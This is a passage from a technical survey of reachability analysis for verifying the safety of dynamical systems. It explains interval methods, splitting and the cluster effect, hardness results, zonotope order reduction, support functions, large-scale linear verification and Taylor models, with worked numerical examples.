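The order of convergence describes only small boxes. On wide ones, a centred form can be worse than direct evaluation. For x² on [−1, 3], the rule for squaring an interval gives the exact range [0, 9], while the centred form gives [−11, 13]. The relative excess also does not shrink near a stationary point. On an interval centred at 0.5, the centred form for x(1 − x) gives a range four times as wide as the true range, however small the interval is, because the excess and the true range both shrink with the square of the interval's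 width.

Neumaier derives a bound on the excess that takes very little computation. In exact arithmetic, for a function of one variable, the excess width is at most the width of D times the width of the input. In the example, the bound is 0.139 and the actual excess is 0.083. Users of a centred form can therefore bound the excess that a single evaluation adds. The bound does not cover excess already in the input set, so the total over many steps remains unknown.

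### Splitting and its cost

Splitting works with any method of evaluation. If [1, 2] is cut in half and x/(1 + x) is evaluated directly on each half, the lower half gives [0.4, 0.75] and the upper half gives [0.5, 0.8]. Their union, [0.4, 0.8], contains all the true values, and its excess is 0.23 instead of 0.5. Ten equal pieces reduce the excess to 0.047, and a hundred reduce it to 0.0047. With the centred form, ten pieces reduce it to 0.0006.

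The number of boxes needed depends on the approximation order s. Cutting each axis of an n-dimensional box into m pieces makes every piece m times narrower, so the bound on the excess falls by a factor of mˢ. Reducing the bound by a factor of R therefore takes R^(1/s) pieces per axis, or R^(n/s) boxes in total. The table gives the number of boxes for a hundredfold reduction.

| Dimension | Order 1 (100 pieces per axis) | Order 2 (10 pieces per axis) | Order 3 (5 pieces per axis) |
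|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 25 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 1 million | 15,625 |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 10¹² | 244 million |
| 24 | 10⁴⁸ | 10²⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁶ |

With a second-order method, a computer that handles a million boxes per second would finish the six-dimensional case in one second, the 12-dimensional case in 12 days, and the 24-dimensional robot arm in about 30 billion years.

Third-order methods need fewer boxes but more work on each. One way to reach order 3 is to compute the exact range of the function's quadratic part. Each variable may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or somewhere in between when the function reaches an extreme value, so by Neumaier's count this approach requires solving up to 3ⁿ systems of linear equations per box in n dimensions, or about 280 billion in 24 dimensions. Kearfott's version may be much faster in typical cases, but Neumaier knew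 of no suitable tests.

Longer horizons also require smaller pieces. With upright boxes and 45-degree steps, Moore's square becomes 16 times too wide over one revolution. To keep each final box no wider than the original square, the user has to cut the square into 16 pieces per axis, or 256 in total. Two revolutions take 65,536 pieces. In n dimensions, if the excess multiplies widths by K at each of k steps, offsetting it takes about K^(kn) pieces. In the 64-dimensional Hadamard example, two steps would need 64⁶⁴ pieces, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. Splitting is therefore a poor remedy for wrapping, since rotating the enclosure removes the same excess with around n³ operations per step.

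### Grids over the whole state space

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids the growth with the horizon by using one fixed grid over the state space. For each grid point it computes a value, such as the closest the system will come to the unsafe states under the best control and the worst disturbances. The sign of the value shows whether the controller can keep the system safe from that state. The method finds these values by solving a partial differential equation one time step at a time.

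Because the grid doesn't change, every time step takes the same amount of computation. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), the computation such an algorithm needs grows linearly with the horizon but exponentially with the number of continuous variables. For systems that switch between several laws of motion, it also grows with the square of the number of laws.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with dimension, as it does for splitting, since M points per axis make Mⁿ points in n dimensions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the totals for 101 points per axis: 10,201 in two dimensions, more than 10⁸ in four and more than 10¹² in six. Storing one number for each point of the six-dimensional grid would take several terabytes. For the robot arm, the grid would have about 10⁴⁸ points. Trying combinations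 of control inputs can add a second factor, exponential in the number of inputs.

Published calculations stay within these limits. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit on standard hardware at about six dimensions. Its five-dimensional example uses 122, 82, 72, 13 and 17 points along the five axes, or about 159 million points. With 122 points on every axis, the grid would have been 170 times larger. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives a similar limit of five or six variables and reports that even small problems take seconds to minutes.

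Coarser grids take less computation but make the values between grid points less reliable. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) computed the values for a vehicle model with six variables. This took more than 115 hours even on a coarsened grid, and the result occupied 2.4 gigabytes, or about 26 points per axis at eight bytes per point. The controller that used these values crashed before completing three laps because interpolation between the grid points was too imprecise. The researchers were comparing the method with their own planner, so they had little reason to tune it. Still, the crash illustrates how standard grid calculations generally differ from interval methods. They approximate the values without enclosing them, so an error can make an unsafe state look safe.

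### Splitting only where the proof needs it

The counts for uniform splitting assume that every part of the set needs equally small boxes, but a safety proof can often use fewer boxes. To show that x/(1 + x) never exceeds 0.68 on [1, 2], direct interval evaluation needs 17 equal pieces. Repeatedly halving only the pieces that fail the check produces nine. Their widths range from 1/4 at the lower end to 1/32 near x = 2, where the function comes closest to the limit.

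This property-guided splitting can save much more in higher dimensions. Suppose a proof needs boxes 1/32 as wide as the whole set wherever the set comes close to the unsafe states. In six dimensions, uniform splitting produces about a billion boxes. If only one corner of the set comes close, the computer can halve all the axes, leave 63 of the 64 pieces as they are, and repeat this four more times on the remaining piece, which gives 316 boxes in total. If a whole face of the set lies close to the unsafe states, however, that face alone needs 32⁵, or about 34 million, of the smallest boxes, so guidance from the property lowers the exponent only from six to five.

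Splitting only the variables that cause the excess also reduces the number of boxes. If just three of the robot arm's 24 variables contribute much to the excess, splitting each of those three into ten pieces makes 1,000 boxes instead of 10²⁴. Some neural-network verifiers choose where to split in a similar way.

A variable needs no splitting if the function is monotonic in it. The slope of x/(1 + x) on [1, 2] lies between 1/9 and 1/4, so the function is increasing and its values at 1 and 2 give the exact range. *If Input Intervals Are Small Enough, Then Interval Computations Are Almost Always Easy* (Lakeyev and Kreinovich, 1995) applies this test to functions of many variables. If no slope interval contains zero, two evaluations at opposite corners of the box give the exact range in any dimension. Otherwise, a program can split only the variables whose slope intervals contain zero and fix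 the rest at their endpoints.

A related technique uses the slopes to cut away parts of the box that cannot contain the minimum or maximum. It often works well on small boxes away from stationary points. But the uncertainty from the curvature adds up over all the variables, while the slope along each axis stays the same. Neumaier shows that a published version of the technique makes no progress on a simple sum of negative squares with more than two variables, and warns that success in one or two dimensions can be very misleading. He is also sceptical of a claim that Taylor models stop the work from growing with dimension. Early experiments by Kearfott and Arazyan in global optimisation suggested that Taylor models delay this growth very little.

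### The cluster effect

Property-guided splitting produces many small boxes around the points where the set comes closest to failing the check. Researchers in global optimisation call this the cluster effect. Du and Kearfott analysed it for functions of several variables in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*.

They considered branch-and-bound methods, which search for the minimum of a function by splitting boxes and discarding those that cannot contain it. To discard a box, the program has to show that the function's lower bound there is above the best value it has found so far. Suppose that at distance d from the minimum, the function is higher by λd². With a method of order s, the lower bound on a box of width ε may be too low by Cεˢ. A box can therefore survive if λd² is less than Cεˢ. Measured in box widths, the surviving region has a radius of

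√(C/λ) · ε^(s/2 − 1),

and the number of boxes in it grows roughly as the n-th power of this radius.

For order 1, the radius in box widths grows as the boxes shrink. If C equals λ, boxes of width 0.01 survive up to ten widths from the minimum, and boxes of width 0.0001 survive up to a hundred widths away. In six dimensions, this raises the number of boxes from roughly 10⁶ to 10¹². For order 2, the radius is √(C/λ) box widths at every box size, so further splitting does not increase the number of boxes in the cluster, but that number is still exponential in the dimension. For order 3, the radius in box widths shrinks as the boxes do, although Neumaier notes that clusters can persist if the function is nearly flat in some direction.

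*The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2014) confirms that bounds must be at least second-order to overcome the exponential dependence on the search's tolerance. It also finds that second-order bounds eliminate the cluster problem if C is below a threshold. In the formula above, a small C makes the surviving radius smaller than one box width. Tightening a second-order method can therefore matter as much as raising its order.

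A safety proof does not have to locate the minimum exactly. If the function measures distance to the unsafe states and its true minimum is g, the boxes around the minimum pass the check once Cεˢ is smaller than g. If the safety margin g is a hundred times smaller, the boxes near the closest point must be ten times narrower with a second-order method and a hundred times narrower with a first-order method. If the margin is zero, the splitting may never end.

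### Hardness results

The failures described so far are specific to particular methods, and a better method might avoid them. Complexity theory shows limits on what any method can achieve across all problems of a given kind. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in a large class called NP. Polynomial time means time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

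A. A. Gaganov proved in 1981 that computing the exact range of a polynomial over a box is NP-hard. The problem remains NP-hard for quadratic polynomials. Kreinovich, Longpré and Buckley show that checking whether direct interval evaluation has given the exact range is also NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time test can recognise every case in which the excess is zero.

Kreinovich and Kosheleva, in *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard*, prove that enclosing the range of a polynomial in an interval is NP-hard even if the interval may be up to k times too wide, for any fixed k above 1. They start from the partition problem, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. For each number s in the list, they let one variable range between −s and s, and they consider the variance of these variables.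 The variance is at most the average of the squares s², and it reaches this limit only if every variable is at an endpoint and the variables sum to zero, which amounts to dividing the list into two groups with equal sums.

The list 1, 2, 3 can be divided into two groups with equal sums, since 1 + 2 = 3, and the variance reaches its limit of 14/3. The list 1, 1, 3 cannot, and its largest variance is 32/9, only 3% below the limit of 33/9. An enclosure twice as wide as the true range would be too coarse to detect this difference. Kreinovich and Kosheleva therefore raise the variance to a high power. For this list, the 23rd power makes the true range less than half as wide as it would be if the numbers could be divided, so even an enclosure twice as wide as the true range is enough to show that they cannot. The proof needs polynomials of high degree, and Kreinovich and Kosheleva leave open whether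 the result also holds for quadratic ones.

Estimating the range remains hard even on small boxes. Neumaier cites a proof by Kreinovich that the problem is NP-hard on a box of width ε if the error has to be below cε² for a small enough constant c. This is consistent with the second-order accuracy of centred forms, because the constant C in their error bound depends on the function and can be large. A third-order method's error would fall below cε² on every sufficiently small box, which is why Neumaier considers it unlikely that any simple method has order 3.

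For discrete-time systems, Kosheleva and colleagues prove that computing the exact ranges of the entries of A³ is NP-hard when the entries of A are intervals. The ranges for A² take only polynomial time, because each entry of A² can be written as a formula that uses each interval coefficient only once. Exact analysis of a linear system with uncertain coefficients is therefore already hard in the worst case at three steps. Since the horizon is fixed at three, the difficulty comes from the size of the matrix.

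The corresponding calculation in continuous time uses the exponential of A. Goldsztejn and Neumaier prove that enclosing it sharply is NP-hard as well. A standard method computes the exponential of a scaled-down matrix and then squares the result repeatedly. They adapt this method and show that their version greatly reduces the excess from dependence.

Undecidability is a stronger limitation than NP-hardness. An NP-hard range can still be computed given enough time, but no algorithm solves every case of an undecidable problem, however long it runs. Reachability over an unlimited horizon is undecidable for broad classes of systems, including the switching systems with three or more variables that Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe. Such systems can simulate a computer by encoding its memory in the exact values of their variables. Deciding whether they ever reach a given state would therefore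 require deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* accordingly warns that its algorithm may not terminate for every switching system.

### From the worst case to a given system

NP-hardness concerns families of problems of unbounded size, so it does not show that any particular system is difficult to analyse. Exact range computation can be practical for a fixed number of variables, since the exponential growth is in the dimension. Undecidability also does not rule out safety proofs for individual systems, because such a proof needs only an over-approximation of the reachable set.

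Lakeyev and Kreinovich prove that hard cases are rare when the input intervals are small. For any given rational function, their monotonicity test finds the exact range for almost all positions of the input box if the box is small enough. The test fails only near points where one of the slopes is zero, and these points take up no volume. The permitted width depends on the function and can be tiny, so sets that have grown over a long horizon may be much too wide for the theorem to apply.

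They also observe that the methods in use at the time overestimated in almost all practical cases, including easy ones. NP-hardness implies only that every fast method must overestimate in some cases, so much of the overestimation in practice may be avoidable.

Structure can make large problems easier to solve. *Milan Hladík's Publications* lists a paper on interval matrices whose cubes are easier to compute. If only one column contains intervals, computing the exact cube takes about as long as for an ordinary matrix. For band matrices, whose non-zero entries all lie close to the diagonal, the cube can be computed to a chosen accuracy in polynomial time. A system has a band matrix if each variable influences only its near neighbours.

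A linear system with a known matrix T is easier still, because the formula for its state after k steps contains each initial variable only once. A computer can therefore find the tightest box, with widths |T^k|w, in polynomial time in any dimension without splitting.

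## Zonotopes and the record on linear systems

The tightest-box formula |T^k|w applies when the starting state is the only uncertainty. Most systems are also subject to new disturbances at every step, and each disturbance gives the reachable set more edges. A zonotope is a shape that can gain these edges without any over-approximation. Zonotopes and related methods have handled linear systems with thousands of variables over thousands of steps, and in one special case a billion variables.

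### Centres and generators

A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_h, called generators. It contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_h g_h, with each β between −1 and 1.

A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis. The starting box in the car example has centre (0.5, 10.5) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5).

To apply a linear map M, a computer multiplies the centre and every generator by M, and the result is exact. For the car, one second moves the centre to (11, 10.5) and turns the generators into (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which span the parallelogram. For a Minkowski sum, the computer adds the two centres and joins the two lists of generators, which is also exact. Adding the gusts' generator, (0, 0.1), turns the parallelogram into the hexagon. After ten seconds the list holds 12 generators, two from the start and ten from the gusts, and they produce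 the polygon with 24 edges.

Moore's square has two generators, (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05). A 45-degree turn changes them to about (0.035, 0.035) and (−0.035, 0.035), and seven more turns return them to their starting values. Upright boxes were 16 times too wide after the same revolution. Adding up the absolute values of the generators gives an upright box at any step. After the first turn, this box is 1.41 times as wide as the square, but the factor doesn't compound because the next step starts from the generators, not from the box.

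Zonotopes also avoid the breakdown of the parallelepiped method, whose errors grew roughly as 4^k on Neumaier's matrix. A zonotope adds each new error as extra generators, which grow only as fast as the system stretches them, roughly as 2^k for this matrix.

### Why the list of generators needs pruning

For a system with ten variables and a disturbance in each, the zonotope gains ten generators per step, going from 10 to 10,010 after 1,000 steps. The number of corners can be far larger. Le Guernic, Girard and Maler (2006) note in *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs* that after about n steps in d dimensions the set can have more than (2n)^(d−1)/√d corners, which is over 10²⁹ here.

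However, every step multiplies the whole list by M, so a run of N steps takes about N²d³/2 multiplications. For ten variables and 1,000 steps, this is 500 million multiplications, or about a second of computing. For 1,000 variables and the same number of steps, it is 5 × 10¹⁴, and the last set alone takes up 8 gigabytes of memory.

The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its dimension, so it reaches 1,001 in the ten-variable example. Order reduction encloses the zonotope in another of lower order. There are two main ways to do this.

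Antoine Girard's method encloses surplus generators in a box. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule for choosing them. Each generator's score is the sum of its absolute entries minus the largest absolute entry. A generator along an axis scores zero because a box can enclose it exactly. The method keeps the generators with the highest scores and replaces the rest with one generator per axis, whose length is the sum of the replaced generators' absolute entries along that axis.

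Joseph Scott's method absorbs surplus generators into n others that form a basis. It writes each surplus generator as a combination of the basis generators and lengthens each basis generator by the absolute value of its coefficient.

Suppose a zonotope in the plane has two long generators, (4, 4) and (−4, 4), and three short ones, (0.3, 0.3), (−0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0). Boxing replaces the short ones with (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), which increases the area by 10%. Absorbing all three into the long ones instead lengthens those by 14% and 11% but increases the area by only 0.3%. But if the long generators were (4, 4) and (4, 4.1), absorbing (0.5, 0) alone would make both about six times as long. The parallelepiped method has the same problem when its basis vectors are nearly parallel.

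Either kind of reduction can bring wrapping back. At order 1, Girard's method boxes the whole set at every step, which makes it the same as the upright-box method, so its widths grow at the rate ρ(|T|). At higher orders, a generator can pass through several steps before the method boxes it, and positive and negative terms cancel during those steps. Ten steps were enough for this cancellation in Revol's digital filter, so a reduction that waited ten steps before boxing each generator would let the widths shrink. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously computed orbits of dynamical systems without the wrapping effect*, introduced high-order zonotopes for this purpose and reported that a high enough order makes the wrapping effect arbitrarily small.

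### Tests of order reduction on nonlinear systems

RAZeR, the reduction method of Krsmanović and colleagues, boxes or absorbs each surplus generator based on estimates of how much excess each option will cause after the next step's map M. The estimate for boxing a generator g is the sum of the entries of |M||g| − |Mg|. This is the same gap as the one between |T|^k and |T^k|.

They tested it on eleven nonlinear scenarios from the ARCH-COMP tool competition and earlier papers, capping the order at 3, 5, 10 or 20, for 44 runs per method.

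| Method | What it does with surplus generators | Runs completed out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| RAZeR | boxes some and absorbs others | 44 |
| Girard | boxes those closest to an axis | 43 |
| Combastel | boxes the shortest | 39 |
| PCA | boxes them along rotated axes | 18 |
| Scott | absorbs them | 9 |

The set exploded in the remaining runs. RAZeR matched or outperformed the best competing method in 82% of cases and took about 10% longer on average.

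RAZeR's advantage over Girard's method depends heavily on the cap on zonotope order. In the ROES scenario, RAZeR's final bound was 8.6 at order 3, against 24.8 for Girard's method, but at order 20 the bounds were almost equal, at 3.56 and 3.59. Raising the cap can help more than choosing a better method. In the LALO-W05 scenario, the bounds at order 3 were 1.35 for RAZeR and 1.69 for Girard's method. Raising the order to 20 cut Girard's bound to 0.06, while its run time rose only from 38 to 43 seconds.

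RAZeR did worse in two scenarios, ROBE and JET. At order 3, its bound was 7.5 times as wide as Combastel's on ROBE and almost six times as wide as Scott's on JET. Krsmanović and colleagues attribute this to poor predictions of the next map. Their explanation is supported by a variant that uses a fixed threshold instead of a prediction, whose bound on ROBE was less than half as wide as Combastel's. Scott's method gave the tightest result on JET at order 3 but failed in 35 of the 44 runs overall, so a user cannot safely choose a method by its average performance.

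### Propagating the initial set and the inputs separately

If the system is linear and its matrix never changes, the computer can avoid mapping a simplified set at all. Le Guernic and colleagues observe that the trouble comes from alternating Minkowski sums, which make simplification necessary, with linear maps, which carry its excess forward. They separate the two operations by writing out the recurrence. If X₀ is the initial set and U the set of possible disturbances at each step, the reachable set after n steps is

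TⁿX₀ ⊕ (U ⊕ TU ⊕ … ⊕ Tⁿ⁻¹U).

The algorithm stores the mapped initial set, the mapped disturbance set and the running sum in the brackets. At each step it adds the current disturbance set to the sum, then multiplies the initial set and the disturbance set by T. Only the sum gains generators, and because the algorithm never multiplies it by T, any excess in it stays the same size.

The sum can even be approximated by a box. The tightest box around a Minkowski sum is the sum of the tightest boxes around its parts, so this method returns the tightest box at every step.

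In the example of the controller that combines two tracking errors, suppose a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction also affects each error at every step. If the method boxes the whole set each time, the box widens by 0.1 on every side per step, and the computed range for each error after 100 steps is −11 to 11. With separate propagation, the disturbances contribute 0.1 × (1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ¼ + ¼ + …), which never exceeds 0.4. The initial set's contribution has almost vanished by then, so the computed range is −0.4 to 0.4, which is exact.

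The run time grows in proportion to Nd³ for N steps and d variables, so doubling the horizon only doubles it. In tests over 100 steps in 2006, the exact version took 8 seconds for 100 variables and 136 seconds for 200. Enclosing the sum in a box barely changed the time but reduced the memory for 200 variables from 133 to 3.7 megabytes.

The method depends on using the same matrix T at every step. A disturbance that is ten steps old has then passed through T¹⁰, whenever it occurred, so one mapped copy of U serves for all disturbances of that age. If the matrix changes, disturbances from different steps pass through different products of matrices. The computer then has to map each one separately, so the number of sets to map grows with the horizon again.

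### Support functions

A safety check often concerns only a few quantities, such as the highest temperature at one point. The support function of a set gives the largest value that a chosen weighted sum of the variables reaches in it. If ℓ is the vector of weights, also called a direction, the support function is

ρ(ℓ) = the largest value of ℓ·x over all x in the set.

In direction ℓ, the support function of a zonotope with center c and generators g₁, …, g_h is ℓ·c + |ℓ·g₁| + … + |ℓ·g_h|. The support function of a Minkowski sum of two sets is the sum of their support functions. For a set mapped by a matrix M, it is the original set's support function in the direction Mᵀℓ, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. The computer can therefore transform the direction instead of the set.

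To find the furthest position the car can reach after ten seconds, for example, the computer starts with the direction (1, 0), which picks out position. Applying Mᵀ ten times turns this into (1, 10). The largest value of position plus ten times speed in the starting box is 1 + 110 = 111 metres, and the gusts add 4.5 metres. The total of 115.5 metres agrees with the exact range, and the computer did not have to construct the 24-edged polygon to find it.

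Checking that a reachable set stays inside a safe region with flat faces takes only one direction per face, but describing the whole set takes many more. According to *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2018), enclosing a convex set in n dimensions to within a relative error ε can take on the order of 1/ε^(n−1) directions. For ten variables and an error of 10%, that is about a billion.

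### Decomposition into pairs of variables

Accurate enclosures take little computation in two dimensions, so Bogomolov and colleagues split the variables into pairs. They compute the powers of T in full dimension but carry out all set operations in two dimensions. The set for each pair at step k is the sum of the contributions of all the initial pairs through T^k. Because every step is calculated from the initial pairs, there is no wrapping as long as the set of possible inputs stays the same.

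The method loses the relations between variables in different pairs. A box-shaped initial set has no such relations, but enclosing the motion during the first time step creates some. Bogomolov and colleagues prove that the resulting error stays below a fixed limit for all time if the system is stable. For an unstable system, their bound grows exponentially with time. The bound also grows with the number of pairs times the sum of their diameters, so for pairs of equal size it is proportional to the square of the dimension.

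In one experiment, the method computed bounds for all times up to the horizon on a system with more than 10,000 variables, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle. On most test models, its bounds were moderately wider than those of SpaceEx, an established tool that uses support functions. On one model derived from a partial differential equation, its bounds were much wider.

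### Choosing the accuracy automatically

All these methods have settings, such as the time step, that users normally tune by trial and error. Wetzlinger and colleagues automate this tuning for linear systems. The user specifies how far any point of the computed set may lie from the true reachable set, and the algorithm chooses the time steps and zonotope orders to stay within that distance. This works because the algorithm propagates the initial set and the inputs separately. Order reduction then affects only the running sum, so the errors it introduces add up over the steps instead of multiplying.

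Knowing the distance also lets the verifier shrink the computed set into an under-approximation, which can prove that a system is unsafe. The verifier tightens the accuracy until one of the two sets proves the system safe or unsafe. On ten standard problems with 48 to 1,000 variables, it correctly proved eight systems safe and two unsafe. The 1,000-variable problem, a model of heat flow, took 59 seconds. The slowest, an unsafe version of a 270-variable model of a space station module, took 191 seconds. Tools tuned by experts were often faster. The under-approximation is also empty if some variables have no uncertainty.

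Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, apply the principle of property-guided splitting to time by aiming only for enough accuracy to prove the given property. Their algorithm prepares sets for a range of time steps, each twice as long as the one before. It starts with a long step, halves the step and tries again if the set for that step touches the unsafe states, and doubles the step after several successes in a row. It fails only where a run with the shortest step throughout would also fail.

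On a 200-variable heat model, the algorithm needed 28 steps, while fixed-step methods used 20,000. On a circuit model with 578 variables, it took 2.6 seconds, compared with 123 seconds for decomposition into pairs and 688 seconds for support functions with a fixed step. The other two methods verified the space station model, but decomposition was too imprecise to do so. Because the algorithm fits its accuracy to one property, each new property requires a new run.

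### A billion variables

The largest systems in this literature are in Bak, Tran and Johnson's *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (2018). They modelled heat spreading through a block on a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points, with one variable for the temperature at each. The model had to be this fine to be accurate. With ten points per side, the computed peak temperature at the centre was more than three times as high.

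The analysis covered 1,000 time steps. Bak and colleagues report a run time of about 30 hours in their text but 13 hours and 26 minutes in their results table.

The only uncertainty in the model was the starting temperature of a heated region, so the initial set was a line segment, which is a zonotope with a single generator. Since there were no disturbances, it stayed a line segment throughout the run. The safety check involved only the temperature at the centre. The computer had to follow one vector through a billion-dimensional space, which is close to an ordinary simulation.

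Following that vector was still difficult. For a system ẋ = Ax, the state at time t is the matrix exponential e^(At) applied to the initial state, and for a million variables this matrix would fill 8 terabytes. *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017) identifies the product of the matrix exponential and a vector v as the main obstacle for large systems. Both papers approximate this product within a Krylov subspace, the set of all linear combinations of v, Av, A²v and so on up to some power. This is fast if A is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. In the heat model, each row has about seven non-zero entries because each point exchanges heat only with its neighbours. The matrix is also symmetric, which saves further memory.

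A bound on the error of this approximation can be far too large to be useful. For a version with a million variables, a standard formula that needs only the size of the matrix gave an error bound of 10 to the power of 16,182,319. A newer formula that uses the results of the calculation gave a bound of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ after 544 iterations.

Another test shows that the initial set can be more complex if the property is simple. Bak and colleagues copied a 28-variable helicopter model 2.7 million times and checked the average of one variable over all the copies. The system had 76 million variables, about 22 million of them uncertain at the start. The analysis took 79 minutes for 300 steps.

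These results are weaker than the proofs described so far. The analysis checks the system only at the time steps. It also uses floating-point arithmetic without rigorous bounds on rounding error, because Bak and colleagues considered fully validated methods infeasible at this size.

### Which assumptions the large results need

The runs below used different machines, so only large differences in run time are meaningful. The three runs on the 578-variable circuit all used the same machine, though.

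| Method and source | Variables | Steps | Run time | Covers times between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate propagation, Le Guernic and colleagues | 200 | 100 | 136 s | no |
| Support functions, run by Bjørn and colleagues | 578 | 50,000 | 688 s | yes |
| Pairs of variables, run by Bjørn and colleagues | 578 | 50,000 | 123 s | yes |
| Property-driven steps, Bjørn and colleagues | 578 | 971 | 2.6 s | yes |
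| Automatic accuracy, Wetzlinger and colleagues | 1,000 | chosen automatically | 59 s | yes |
| Krylov subspace, circuit, Bak and colleagues | 10,923 | 20,000 | 3.8 s | no |
| Krylov subspace, helicopters, Bak and colleagues | 76 million | 300 | 79 min | no |
| Krylov subspace, heat, Bak and colleagues | 1 billion | 1,000 | 13 to 30 h | no |

Every system in the table is linear, with a known, constant matrix. This assumption makes long horizons practical because the algorithm can go back to the initial set at every step. Uncertain coefficients would remove this advantage, since exact bounds are then NP-hard to compute even for three steps. The disturbances must also come from a set that does not depend on the state.

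Beyond a few thousand variables, the analyses rely on sparse matrices and on having few uncertain starting variables or few directions to check. Bak and colleagues need to store one number for each pairing of an uncertain variable with a direction, so a million uncertain variables and 100 directions take about 800 megabytes per time step. Checking a million directions would take 8 terabytes.

None of these methods reduces the growth of the exact reachable set. Many of the test models describe heat flow or vibrating structures, in which differences between trajectories tend to die out or stay bounded. In a system that stretched its reachable set at every step, growth of the initial uncertainty would limit the horizon even for an exact method.

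For nonlinear systems, an algorithm cannot calculate the inputs' contribution separately from the initial set's, because the system's slopes change from step to step and the linearisation error depends on the whole current set.

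## Taylor models and the record on nonlinear systems

With Taylor models, the idea of going back to the initial set at every step extends to nonlinear systems. A Taylor model expresses the current state as a polynomial in the initial uncertainties plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. According to Neumaier, mathematical physicists used such expressions in computer-assisted proofs from around 1980. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino popularised them from 1996 with COSY INFINITY, a software package for designing particle beams.

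### A polynomial and its remainder

A Taylor model of order n for a function f consists of a polynomial p of degree at most n and an interval that contains f(x) − p(x) for every x in a given range. Neher and colleagues give two examples of order 2, for x between −ln 2 and ln 2, or about ±0.693:

eˣ: 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112]

cos x: 1 − x²/2 + [0, 0.010]

To multiply them, the computer proceeds as follows:

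1. Multiply the two polynomials. The x² terms cancel, which leaves 1 + x − x³/2 − x⁴/4.
2. Keep the terms up to degree 2 and replace the others by their ranges, [−0.167, 0.167] and [−0.058, 0].
3. Multiply each polynomial by the other model's remainder, using interval arithmetic. This gives [−0.112, 0.112] and [0, 0.020].
4. Multiply the two remainders, which gives at most ±0.002.
5. Add all these intervals to form the new remainder.

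The result is 1 + x + [−0.339, 0.301]. The true error lies between −0.155 and 0.078, so this remainder interval is nearly three times as wide as necessary. The paper prints the interval as [−0.295, 0.485] because of misplaced decimal points, but that interval is also valid.

On such a wide range of x, plain interval arithmetic gives a narrower enclosure of eˣ cos x, from 0.384 to 2, compared with −0.033 to 1.995 for the Taylor model. If the range of x is ten times narrower, the Taylor model's remainder becomes about 1,400 times narrower, and its excess width is 0.0007, compared with 0.0026 for interval arithmetic.

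Before substituting one Taylor model into another, a program must check that the inner model's range lies within the interval where the outer model's bound holds. Neher and colleagues give an example in which a program skips this check and substitutes the model for cos x into the one for eˣ. At x = 0 the result is [2.339, 2.662], which misses the correct value, e ≈ 2.718, because cos 0 = 1 and the bound for eˣ holds only up to x = 0.693.

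### One step of a nonlinear system

Neher and colleagues use the system u' = v, v' = u², with starting values u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, where a and b are between −0.05 and 0.05. They use polynomials of degree 3 and time steps of 0.1.

Picard iteration finds the polynomials. The computer inserts a guess for u and v into the right-hand sides of the equations and integrates over the time τ since the start of the step. If the guess is that u and v stay at their starting values, this gives

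u = 1 + a − τ + bτ,

v = −1 + b + τ + 2aτ + a²τ.

Two more rounds produce every term up to degree 3. To find the remainders, the computer guesses an interval for each variable, adds it to the polynomial and integrates once more. If the result lies inside the polynomials plus the guessed intervals, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that they contain all the solutions. At τ = 0.1 the set is

u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [−0.000051, 0.000079],

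v = −0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a² + [−0.000176, 0.000161].

Both formulas contain the same a and b, so the model preserves the dependence between u and v. For example, u − v varies by about ±0.087 in the model, while a box around the same set would allow ±0.116. The term 0.1a² makes the set curved, which no box or zonotope can be. The remainders account for only 0.1% of the width of u and 0.3% of the width of v.

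The next step starts from these polynomials. It doubles the coefficient of a² in v to 0.2, introduces terms in ab and b², and roughly doubles the width of the remainders.

The curved shape makes a large difference over a longer run. Neher and colleagues compared COSY with AWA, Lohner's implementation of the QR method, using polynomials of degree 18 in both. The enclosures were similar at first, but AWA's began to grow rapidly near time 2.8, and the program could not continue past 3.75. COSY was still producing usable enclosures at time 6.

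### Why the remainder still grows

COSY needed additional techniques for that run. The method described so far, the naive Taylor model method, propagates the remainder by interval arithmetic. Each new remainder must contain the old one, so it never gets narrower, and it often grows exponentially.

For a linear system x_k = Tx_{k−1}, the polynomial part is exact apart from rounding, but each step multiplies the remainder's widths by |T|, as it does the widths of an axis-aligned box. If each step rotates the plane by 45 degrees, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 1 in about 107 steps.

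Berz and Makino developed two remedies. Shrink wrapping enlarges the polynomial slightly so that it covers the remainder, which the computer then resets to zero. Neher and colleagues demonstrate it on the Taylor models

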